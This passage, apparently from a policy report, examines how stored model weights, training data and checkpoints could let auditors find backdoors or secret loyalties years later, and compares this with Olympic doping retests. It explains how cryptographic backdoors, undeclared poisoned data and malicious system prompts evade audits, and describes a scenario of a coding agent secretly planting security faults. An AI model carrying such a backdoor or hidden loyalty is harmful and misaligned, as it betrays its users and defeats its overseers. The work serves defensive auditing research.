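A leaked trigger would be an even better clue. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched into French or German when a prompt contained certain triggers. Some internal features distinguished prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so the result is better evidence that auditors could confirm and study a backdoor than that they could find one. A feature that detected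 the trigger also did not necessarily control the model's subsequent behaviour.

Cheaper computing could help even if methods didn't improve, since auditors could run many agents and pool their findings, as Anthropic did in its auditing game. AI systems that some researchers call automated alignment researchers might also invent better methods. In one small test of this idea, the overnight search for better settings in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues found none that helped. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a more modest form of automation, in which a language model reads their rankings, proposes new prompts and repeats the search until it finds the trigger. They didn't test it because of the cost, so for now a person has to interpret the results.

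### Backdoors that may stay hidden

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few insignificant digits on the form. The researchers prove that in some cases the bank could not find the backdoor by examining the model.

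One proof applies to any model, but only if the bank is limited to black-box access. The firm builds the backdoor around a digital signature, which is easy to produce with a secret key and practically impossible to forge without it. The bank could query the honest and altered models for as long as it liked without finding an input on which they differed. An auditor with a deposit could also inspect the weights, so this proof is an argument for handing them over.

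The other proof is more troubling because the bank has both the weights and the training data. The firm uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method requires. To distinguish the altered model from a clean one, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Waiting five years would help only if someone found such an algorithm in that time.

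This second result covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It does not cover modern language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes the same limit, but uses cryptographic tools to plant backdoors in deep learning models. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that it works as before but nobody can tell how. A developer that deposited an obfuscated model would need to explain why it was obfuscated.

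The attacker in these proofs also controls the training, unlike a stranger who leaves poisoned text on a website. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning the data would probably leave signs that existing statistical tests could find. They also show that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input. But this requires the user to know roughly how much the attacker alters an input, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

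### When somebody has kept the trigger

Christiano and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by giving the defender an easier task. The defender only has to decide whether one particular input triggers a backdoor, not search the whole model for one.

They set this up as a game. The attacker starts with an honest model, and chance selects an input to be the trigger. The attacker then makes an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest model on no more than a small fraction of inputs, ε. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is roughly

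1 − c × d × ε

and never less than one half, since the defender can always guess. Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs that models of the type can label yes or no in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and the altered model differs on one input in a billion, then d × ε is one in a million and the defender will almost always be right. If it differs on one input in a thousand, the formula guarantees very little.

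The defence works by training new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers. Since the altered inputs are rare, most samples contain none of them. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on a suspicious input, that input is probably the trigger. With realistic computing power, the defence still works for any type of model that can be learned efficiently from examples. Some simpler types allow a faster check. In a decision tree, for instance, the defender only needs to see whether the input ends up on an unusually long branch.

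Detection fails for types of model that are rich enough to hide an obfuscated program, again under standard cryptographic assumptions. It also requires the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could hide it too easily, and real attackers usually do choose. A language model with billions of weights is also so flexible that the formula gives little reassurance. Saved prompts can therefore be very valuable in a re-audit. If a coding model inserts a serious flaw into a bank's software in 2028 and the bank still has the conversation, the auditor can start from inputs that may contain the trigger instead of searching for one from scratch.

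The outlook is better for compromises that enter through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that if an attacker uses labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule about which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can learn the rule too. The defender can do this by repeating the training, since that is how the model learned the rule.

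Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule used a secret key that mixed all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which are often the hardest thing to get. In one experiment, defenders used an existing search method to look for their own examples, which worked well for triggers of up to eight phrases that had to appear together but mostly failed at ten.

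According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted through something other than the labels of poisoned data, such as the weights or the randomness used in training. Later techniques are least likely to find these backdoors, and the people who can insert them are mainly the insiders whom a copy held by outside auditors is meant to guard against.

### What stored records and data could add

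A training record might help where the weights alone cannot, but only if the developer made the right kind during training. A saved list of the random numbers used in training would not reveal the white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the altered numbers look as random as unaltered ones. Somebody other than the developer would have to supply the numbers before training, or several parties would have to generate them together. The developer would also have to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than ordinary training. Such a proof also assumes a standard procedure, whereas much of what an AI company contributes is its own expertise in training models.

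Stored data may be equally hard to interpret at first. Banerjee and Aarne know of no test for some kinds of poisoning. One is Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge fails to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers tell it exactly how the attack works. Another is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's apparently harmless output. A developer that kept only the data that looked suspicious in 2026 might therefore throw away the evidence. It should also record which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, because subliminal learning works only between models with the same base model.

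### What an audit in 2031 would need

An attacker could use public web text to poison a model so that a fixed phrase makes it write insecure code. If methods for finding such backdoors keep improving as they did between 2025 and 2026, an audit in 2031 should have a better chance of finding this one than an audit today. But those methods would have to work on much larger models. The largest in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested nothing above about 9 billion. Auditors would also need clean models from a similar training process to set a fair threshold for suspicion. If nobody keeps such models from 2026, auditors in 2031 may have no good way to tell when their detector is wrong, even if it is more sensitive.

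Detecting a secret loyalty that operates all the time would require further advances. Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues explicitly exclude hidden behaviour without a narrow trigger, because their imitator would learn it along with everything else. Here, a well-founded suspicion about whom the model serves may help the auditor more than five years of progress in scanning.

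If an insider used a cryptographic backdoor, even better methods might not find it. The auditors would have to rely on someone outside the company having supplied the random numbers for training in 2026 and obtained proof that the developer used them.

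## What has to be kept, and how would an outside copy reveal tampering?

Auditors who open a deposit in 2031 will have only what the developer put there in 2026. The final weights are enough to run the model and test how it behaves. Auditors need many more files to find out where a behaviour came from, or whether the developer gave a true account of the training. A developer could easily discard some of these files without realising that anyone would want them.

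### What goes into the deposit

The table gives, for each item, a question that auditors could not answer without it.

| Item | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | How does the model respond to a test that nobody had invented at its release? |
| Checkpoints | At what point in training did the behaviour appear? |
| Training data, in the order used | Which documents taught the model the behaviour? |
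| Reinforcement-learning tasks, graders and recorded attempts | What did the developer reward the model for doing? |
| Training code | Did the program do anything to the weights besides train them on the data? |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Would the declared recipe have produced these weights? |
| Random seeds | Can auditors repeat a stretch of training? |
| System prompts | What standing instructions did the model have when it gave a suspicious answer? |
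| Software, and a description of the hardware | Can anyone still run the model and get the same answers? |

A checkpoint must include more than the weights if auditors are to restart training from it. At each training step, the model reads a batch of data and a program called the optimiser adjusts the weights, partly according to running averages of its earlier adjustments. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a client has paid another company to carry out. According to the paper, the auditor also needs the optimiser's averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of the adjustments), the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. Without them, the restarted run may take a different course even if it starts from the correct weights.

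A random seed is a starting number from which a computer generates a series of apparently random numbers, used for instance to shuffle the data. The seed takes up almost no space, but the deposit also needs the generator that produces the series. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different series from the same seed because each has its own generator.

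Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest part of training to preserve. Web text exists before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data by attempting tasks, and a grader scores the attempts. Suppose a model has learned to favour a certain company. The tasks may look innocent, such as writing briefings on the chip market, and the favouritism may come entirely from a grader that scored flattering briefings slightly higher. Auditors with the tasks but not the grader would miss it. If the grader was another AI model, they need that model's weights too, and if the tasks involved live websites, they need a record of what the sites returned during training.

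System prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, are short and easy to overlook. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor. The weights in use would then match the deposited ones exactly, and the only evidence of tampering would be a few words in the system prompt, which would be lost if nobody had saved it.

The software matters because chips and programs go out of date. According to *CRIUgpu* (2025), the training program Megatron-LM is meant to give identical checkpoints when someone runs the same job twice, but only in the same hardware and software environment. Few people will still have a 2026 environment in 2031. Imitating the old chips is a partial remedy. *Hawkeye* (Badash and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reproduces an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.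 The program succeeded in every test on large matrices. Using it requires knowing which type of chip did the original work, so a developer should at least record that.

### What storage would cost

Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes. At about 4 bytes per token, the text takes up 80 terabytes. Each full checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes, or 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages.

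AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, charges $0.00099 per gigabyte a month for its cheapest archive, or about $1 per terabyte, the same price it announced at launch (AWS, 2019). Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reports that demand from AI data centres has doubled the price of both hard drives and solid-state drives. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* prices a 30-terabyte solid-state drive at $22,600, which at the ratio in its title implies about $40 per terabyte for hard drives.

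| Contents | Size | Cloud archive, per year | Hard drives, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and training text | 82 terabytes | $1,000 | $3,300 |
| 1,000 full checkpoints | 14 petabytes (14,000 terabytes) | $166,000 | $570,000 |
| 500,000 full checkpoints | 7 exabytes (7 million terabytes) | $83 million | $280 million |

The cost of storing the weights and text would be negligible for a company that can afford to train such a model. A thousand checkpoints would cost about as much per year as one employee. The last row gives a rough figure for the bottleneck that Banerjee and Aarne expected from a complete trail, assuming a checkpoint at each of 500,000 training steps. A custodian that wanted its own disks might also have trouble getting them, since Tom's Hardware reports that hard drives are sold out through 2027.

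These figures cover only the storage space for one copy. They leave out security staff, retrieval fees, and the computers needed for a re-audit. They also leave out images, video and recordings from reinforcement learning, which could easily take up more space than the text.

### Why a sample of the data is not enough

A developer might offer auditors a random sample of its training data instead of the whole set. It may have commercial or legal reasons for keeping the rest private, but saving money would be a weak excuse, since storing 80 terabytes costs about $1,000 a year.

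Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, who found that the number needed hardly changed when models learned from much more clean data. If documents average 2,000 tokens, 20 trillion tokens make 10 billion documents. Suppose that 250 of those are bad and the developer deposits a million at random. The chance that the deposit contains even one bad document is

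1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 10,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 per cent. To have an even chance of including one, the developer would have to hand over about 28 million documents, and for a 95 per cent chance about 120 million.

Even then, the auditors would have one strange document among 120 million, with little reason to notice it. A 1 per cent sample would preserve two or three of the 250 on average, probably too few to reveal a shared source or date. The auditors also couldn't repeat any of the training from a sample, since that requires every document in the batch.

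If the developer refuses to deposit all the text, it would help to keep a hash of every document along with the sample. At 32 bytes each, 10 billion hashes take up only 320 gigabytes. If somebody later finds a suspicious web page, the auditors could hash it and check whether that exact page was in the training data. The hashes wouldn't help them search for similar pages.

### Comparing the files

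The simplest check is for the custodian to hash every file on the day of the deposit and give the list of hashes to several other parties, who can later confirm that nobody has altered the stored copies. Auditors can also compare the deposited weights with the ones in use. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks of this kind, preferably through a hardware-enforced channel, so that the developer's staff cannot simply report the expected result.

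Two hashes can differ without any wrongdoing. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and that changes the hash just as a backdoor would. The deposit should contain every version that customers use, or the program that converts one version into another. With the program, auditors could run the conversion themselves and check whether they get the same file.

Suppose the hash of a deployed coding model no longer matches the one on record. The hash shows only that something has changed, so auditors can't use it to check whether the change was a routine update, as the company may claim. If they also hold a copy of the earlier weights, they can subtract those from the current ones. Small differences spread evenly through the model would fit with compression, while larger ones concentrated in a few layers would suggest that somebody had retrained or edited those layers.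 The auditors can then run both versions on the same prompts and study where the answers differ. Haselhorst and colleagues had to train an imitation of their suspect model to make this sort of comparison, but here the auditors would have the real earlier version.

Comparing a deposited copy with a later version of the model works best when few legitimate changes separate them. If the company has spent three months improving the model, a backdoor may account for only a tiny part of the difference. Regular deposits would limit the legitimate changes by keeping the time between copies short.

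Checkpoints allow a similar comparison within a single training run. If auditors know how to trigger the bad behaviour, they can test the middle one of 1,000 checkpoints. If the behaviour is there, they test an earlier checkpoint, and if not, a later one. By halving the range each time, they need about ten tests to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the behaviour appeared. In the illustrative model, that reduces the search from 10 billion documents to about 10 million. This would help less if the poison was spread throughout training, because the behaviour might build up slowly, and the documents just before it became visible might have contributed no more than the rest.

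### Checking that the data produced the weights

A developer could deposit the right weights with the wrong data, and comparing hashes would not reveal the mismatch. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that a given dataset produced a given model. The developer hands over a "training transcript" containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

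Under their protocol, the developer hashes all the data before training and uses the hash to make the random seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Without this rule, a developer could invent a plausible training history afterwards, most crudely by claiming that training started from weights that were already finished.

After training, the auditors carry out these checks:

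1. They confirm that the last checkpoint is the model under examination.
2. They hash the data, work out the seed, and check the starting weights and the data order against it.
3. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, they take about 1 per cent of the documents and test whether the model had just learned them.
4. They look for stretches in which the weights moved unusually far, or the model's error on unseen text jumped.
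5. They repeat the training for any suspicious stretches and a few random ones, and check that the new weights come out close to the recorded ones.

The third check relies on a habit of language models that Choi and colleagues believe nobody had documented before. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as

memorisation of a document = average error on unseen documents − error on that document

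A genuine checkpoint should usually show the most memorisation of the data used in training just before it was saved. To test this, auditors need four sets of measurements, each on 1 per cent of the data. Reading a document takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the test takes 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training, not counting any retraining.

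Choi and colleagues tried to defeat their own checks, mainly with a version of GPT-2 that had 124 million weights. When they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no sign of having memorised the earlier text. Made-up checkpoints designed to smooth over a jump failed the memorisation test, since no training had produced them. The researchers also trained the model on undeclared data during one stretch of training. The memorisation test did not detect this, because auditors can't test for documents they don't know about. But the weights changed more than usual, and repeating that stretch confirmed that the record was false.

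The smallest addition in the GPT-2 tests was 5 per cent of one stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation contained about 287,000 tokens, roughly a ninetieth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect additions small enough to plant a backdoor, or small direct edits to the weights. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the seed would have to be computed from data that don't exist yet. These gaps are serious for a deposit. The protocol would be good at exposing a developer that lied about a large part of its training data, but a developer could plant a backdoor while lying about much less.

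### Training that auditors can repeat exactly

Small additions go undetected partly because the fifth check has to allow some tolerance. Even an honest developer usually can't repeat a stretch of training and get exactly the same weights. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, and the small differences grow over thousands of steps.

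*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method of repeating stretches of training, also tested software settings that reduce this randomness. The settings halved the discrepancy in an image-recognition model, but they slowed training considerably and made the model less accurate. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) later eliminated the discrepancy across three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model and for fine-tuning GPT-2.

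The most ambitious attempt so far is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues made every chip add numbers in the same order and apply the same rounding rules. They recorded a hash at each of the 80,957 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single computer and see whether the hash matches. Auditors don't need to set a tolerance because a faithful repeat gives exactly the same hash, and even one undeclared document would change it. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to check different steps.

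Exact repetition would also reduce the storage problem. The developer could keep 1,000 checkpoints and a hash for each of the 500,000 steps, and auditors could recompute any state in between. The hashes would take up about 16 megabytes, while saving every state would take exabytes. But Gensyn found that its method made training about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary run. A developer that spends $100 million on computing would have to spend another $400 million, far more than it could save on disks. Leading developers are unlikely to accept this for the sake of a possible audit. *Hawkeye* suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which the developer trains as usual and the auditor does the extra work of imitating the developer's chips, but the paper covers only matrix multiplication, which is one part of a training run.

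Fine-tuning is easier to repeat. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. In their system, the company doing the training has to seal its records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat, so it can't alter the records of those steps afterwards. The auditor still has to choose well. If one of 200 steps is false and the auditor repeats 10 at random, the chance of picking it is 5 per cent. If ten are false, the chance of picking at least one is 41 per cent. There may be only one false step to find, because every later step can follow correctly from the altered weights.

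Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual changes in the weights or the model's error. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests where the company had altered the learning rate. When the company had skipped updates, which left few unusual signs, the audit took 38 per cent longer than random checking. The researchers also set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Auditors with a stored copy could improve poor odds by repeating more steps over the years. None of these experiments covered reinforcement learning, so the exact methods don't yet cover a part of training where somebody could plant a loyalty through a grader.

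### When the deposit is false

A dishonest developer could deposit a clean model and give customers a different one, or present false or incomplete training data, so the custodian might keep the wrong files for ten years. Aguirre and Millet (2024) warn about both kinds of deception in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*.

Someone other than the developer has to observe the model in use to check that it matches the deposited copy. An auditor could pose as a customer, send the same prompts to the public service and the deposited copy, and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution but probably miss a version that behaves differently only when a trigger is present.

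Saved conversations offer a better test of that case. Suppose a bank still has the session in which a coding model inserted a serious flaw. The auditors can give the deposited weights the same prompt and calculate how likely they were to produce that code. If the probability is close to zero, the bank was probably using a different model or a different system prompt. This test requires the original system prompt and other settings, which is another reason to include them.

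A customer could alter a saved conversation before giving it to an auditor. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem with cryptographic receipts. In its example, banks jointly train a model to judge creditworthiness without showing one another their customers' data. Lycklama and colleagues note that even a trusted auditor can't do much if the banks hand over altered data after a complaint. In their system, training produces a receipt that links the data to the model, and each customer's receipt also covers the prediction. A later audit can check that everyone has supplied the original files. The system is designed for machine learning on private data, and a chatbot company would need a version that could handle millions of conversations.

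Secure hardware might provide the link at the developer's end. Aguirre and Millet describe a demonstration in which a security chip found in most servers recorded hashes of the software, training data and finished weights, and produced a certificate binding them together. They say this lets a verifier attest that the training introduced no backdoors. That claim seems too strong, because they also say the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no outsider had audited the system. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, are another possible link.

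The developer could also deposit the right weights but remove incriminating documents from the data. Choi and colleagues' rule that the random seed must come from a hash of the training data makes this hard to do after training. Suppose the developer trained on 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and deposits all but those 250. When the auditors hash the smaller set, they get a different seed, which generates different starting weights and a different data order. The recorded starting weights don't match the new ones, and the checkpoints don't fit the new order. To hide the omission, the developer would have to forge the entire training record.

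The rule gives much less protection against a person who plans ahead. An insider could compute the seed from the clean documents and then add the poisoned ones during training without declaring them. The order would look right, and the addition would be too small for the statistical tests to detect. To catch it, auditors would have to repeat exactly the training steps in which the poisoned documents were added.

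If the poisoned documents are in the declared data, the deposit can be honest and every check will succeed. Repeating the training proves where the model came from, but someone still has to find the poisoned documents. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from what their system can detect. Donaghy and colleagues say that repeating the training exactly lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present in a model, but that is true only if the auditor can recognise those biases in the data.

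### When the deposit comes too late

Suppose a company deposits its model in April and an intruder alters the company's copy in May. The custodian still has the clean version, so the hashes differ and auditors can compare the two copies to see what the intruder changed. If the intruder had altered the model in March, the company would have unknowingly deposited the altered version, and the hashes would match. The deposit would preserve evidence of the tampering, but auditors would have to recognise the fault without a clean version for comparison.

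Checkpoints deposited during training would help auditors if, for example, someone tampered with the model in March. The February checkpoint would still be clean, and repeating the training from there would not produce the weights recorded in April. Checkpoints would help less if the training data had contained poisoned web text since the first week, because hardly any would predate it. To get a clean version, the auditors would have to remove the suspect documents and train the model again, which for a large model could cost as much as the original run.

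It would therefore make sense to start well before release. A developer may refuse to hand over terabytes of weights every month, for reasons of security as much as cost. But it could send a hash of the data before training and a hash of each checkpoint as it is produced, which would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. The hashes would make it much harder for the developer to substitute a cleaned-up file when it later deposited the copies.

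## Is it any use to find a compromise years later?

AI companies replace their leading models every few months. If an auditor opens a deposit in 2029 and finds a backdoor in a model from 2026, the model will probably be one that hardly anyone still runs. If somebody planted the backdoor to weaken a bank's software or slant a minister's briefings, it will have had three years to do so. On this view, a re-audit finds problems too late for anyone to act on them, and the effort should go into checking models before release.

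The objection is correct about some compromises. If a model's only fault was to slant its answers about one election, discovering this after the next election will help historians more than voters. But a model's effects can outlast the model, and the prospect of later discovery might deter some people from tampering.

### What outlives the model

Developers train new models on text that older models wrote, and use older models to write training code and grade answers. In its coup report, Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. An auditor who found that a retired model was compromised would have a reason to distrust every model descended from it.

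It is far from certain, though, that a successor would inherit the compromise. A successor trained from scratch would not pick up a trait through subliminal learning. A backdoor that needs a rare password would seldom show in the old model's ordinary output, so the successor would have little to learn from. A capable model that pursued a loyalty would be more dangerous, because it could slip a bias into the graders or code it wrote for its successor.

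If the loyalty did survive, auditors could in principle find it in the newest model without the old one. But it may be easier to find in the old model, which will probably be worse at hiding it, and the auditors will have tools from several years after that model's release. Once they know whom the old model served, they can test its successors for that particular loyalty, which is a much narrower search.

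Replacing a model also doesn't repair the code it has written. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a coding agent adds subtle faults when it sees signs of American software, such as a naming style that only federal contractors use. The faults, such as gaps in the logic that checks a user's identity, are rare enough to pass for an AI programmer's ordinary mistakes. By the time researchers discover the compromise, Chinese intelligence has already used the faults to get into banks and military systems. The discovery comes too late to prevent that attack, but the owners still need to know which systems remain open to another.

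Auditors could use the stored weights to help those owners find the planted faults, in addition to warning them. If the auditors know the trigger, they can run the old model on thousands of programming tasks with and without it, and collect examples of the faults. Programmers can then search existing software for the same patterns. The search will miss many faults if they vary as much as ordinary bugs do.

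The people responsible may also still work at the company. An employee who planted a secret loyalty in a model in 2026 could be running a larger project in 2029, and the company would want to know. But the weights and training data alone may prove that someone tampered with the model without showing who did it. Investigators would also need logs of which accounts changed the data or the training code, and the company could easily delete those in a routine cleanup.

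### Would the risk of discovery deter anyone?

Some simple figures show how repeated audits might deter tampering. They are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Say that the first audit finds a compromise with a probability of 20 per cent, and that each of five yearly re-audits has a 15 per cent chance of finding one that is still hidden. The chance that somebody finds it within five years is

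1 − 0.80 × 0.85^5 ≈ 0.645

or about 64.5 per cent, more than three times the chance at the first audit. But this treats every re-audit as a fresh chance. A backdoor that defeats the auditors in 2027 may well defeat them in 2028 for the same reason, and some backdoors may defeat them every time.

| Assumption about the audits | Chance of discovery within five years |
|---|---|
| Each re-audit is an independent chance | 64.5% |
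| All five re-audits succeed or fail together | 32% |
| Re-audits are independent, but half of all compromises are impossible to find | 32% |
| This particular compromise is impossible to find | 0% |

A knowledgeable insider can choose which row applies. Someone able to plant a cryptographic backdoor has little to fear from re-audits, however many there are. A less skilled attacker has more to fear if methods improve and the 15 per cent rises.

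To deter tampering, discovery also has to lead to punishment. *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* cites an estimate that athletes must see at least a 30 per cent chance of punishment to be deterred. If the same threshold applied to people who tamper with models, a 64.5 per cent chance of discovery would deter them only if they expected at least a 47 per cent chance of being identified and punished afterwards. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, they would have to expect punishment after almost every discovery.

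The prospect of being caught years later would deter few of the likely culprits. An engineer who uses a company account and lives under a working legal system has good reason to worry, but a foreign intelligence officer or an anonymous person who posts poisoned text on a public website does not. An executive who plans to seize power may expect to control the courts before the third re-audit. Deterrence is therefore a better argument for deposits when the main worry is ordinary employees than when it is spies or would-be dictators.

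### Sport has tried this

The International Olympic Committee has kept all athletes' doping samples from summer Games since 2004 so that they can be retested later (Kolliari-Turner, Oliveira Lima and colleagues, 2021, *Analysis of Anti‑Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results*). Officials had eight years to bring a case from a stored sample, and they have ten for samples collected since 2015. The International Testing Agency (ITA), an independent body founded in 2018, now runs the storage and the retests. It plans to keep every sample from the 2026 Winter Games for up to ten years (ITA, 2026).

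The figures below come from the IOC (2017) for Beijing and from ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) for the London retests.

| Games | Tests at the time | Samples selected for retesting | Violations from retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 2,727 | 73 |

Of the 65 Beijing athletes on the IOC's list, 43 had won medals. After the London retests, the IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. These figures don't measure how common doping was, because officials chose samples partly based on the risk in each sport and country and on tips from investigations.

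One advance in chemistry explains most of the London cases. Laboratories look for metabolites, the substances the body turns a drug into, and some of these stay in urine much longer than others. After the Games, laboratories began testing for long-lasting metabolites of common steroids, which revealed doping that had stopped too early for the older tests to detect. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, counted 61 weightlifters whose samples from the two Games failed on retesting. Two steroids, stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, accounted for 58 of them. In the men's under-94-kilogram event in London, all three medallists failed.

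Such discoveries can come unevenly. Retests of the Beijing samples led to five cases in 2009 and 60 in 2016. Retesting every year with the 2009 methods might have found almost nothing for years. The IOC advises against retesting before a new method exists, partly because each sample contains a limited amount of urine. Auditors can run stored weights as often as they like, but their time is limited, so they too might do better to wait for a new technique than to retest on a fixed schedule.

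Officials also had to decide whom to retest first. For samples from the 2016 Games in Rio, the ITA started with athletes who were still competing, so that the results would arrive before the next Games in Paris (ITA, 2023). The equivalent for AI would be to start with old models whose descendants are still in use.

Retests led to penalties, including for organisations. The international weightlifting federation suspended nine of its national members for a year because each had at least three violations from the retests. But some consequences came too late. One London silver medallist in wrestling had died by the time the IOC dealt with his case. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) reports that the Australian sprinter Ella Nelson just missed the 200-metre final in Rio, finishing behind a Bulgarian whose stored sample later tested positive. It was the only Olympic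 event of Nelson's career. In October 2026, ten years after Rio, a sports court confirmed another violation, by a Belarusian wrestler.

### Did the retests put anyone off?

Fewer retests have come back positive from the Rio Olympics than from London. AP reported a total of ten Rio cases in January 2026, and ITA (2026) added a weightlifter in March. The Rio laboratory already had the newer steroid test during the Games, according to Dopinglist's *Re-analysis program for the Olympic Games Rio 2016 is launched*. Retesting with a method that the laboratory has already used should find fewer cases, whether or not the prospect of retesting deterred anyone.

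The IOC's lists give some reason to doubt that retesting deters doping. At least seven athletes appear on both the Beijing list and the London one. They were still doping in 2012, although the IOC had publicly punished five people after retesting Beijing samples in 2009. The lists can't show how many others stayed clean because they were afraid of being caught.

*Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* cites research in which athletes rated later retests half as strong a deterrent as the risk of prompt detection. If discoveries by the yearly re-audits are given half weight in the illustrative calculation, the 64.5 per cent falls to about 42 per cent. *Strategic priorities and barriers to an effective anti-doping programme* surveyed 31 leaders of European anti-doping bodies. Sixteen thought education was the best deterrent, while 11 chose a high risk of detection, a category that included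 storing and retesting samples along with other improvements to testing.

Simulations give more favourable results. Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, modelled athletes who decide whether to dope and officials who store some of their samples. Storing more samples and keeping them longer both reduced doping, with diminishing returns. Longer storage deterred doping more than retesting additional samples did, but the extra retesting caught more of it. Westmattelmann and colleagues assumed that tests improve over time and that many athletes weigh the risk of getting caught. Their model shows how deterrence would work if athletes behave this way, but it can't establish that they do.

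### When the institution is the culprit

The 2014 Winter Games in Sochi are a less encouraging case. *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026) names the Russian government, the national anti-doping agency and the domestic intelligence service as central actors in the doping there. Whistleblowers and journalists exposed it, not laboratory tests. The IOC then had the Sochi samples retested and brought cases against 43 athletes, most of whom won their appeals at the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

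If an AI company's leadership had planted a loyalty in its model, the case would be more like the organized doping at Sochi than like one weightlifter taking steroids. The first clue might well come from an employee. Auditors with a copy of the weights would then have a considerable advantage, because they could check the employee's claim against a model the company could no longer alter. They might still fail to prove which engineers knew about the loyalty.

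### Where the comparison fails

A positive urine test at least identifies a suspect, because the sample came from one person's body, whereas hundreds of people may have worked on a model and strangers wrote most of its training text. A laboratory also has a list of banned substances to look for, and an athlete can't change the metabolites that a steroid leaves behind, but someone who plants a backdoor can design it to be hard to find. Testers collect the urine themselves, while auditors depend on the developer to supply the weights and training data.

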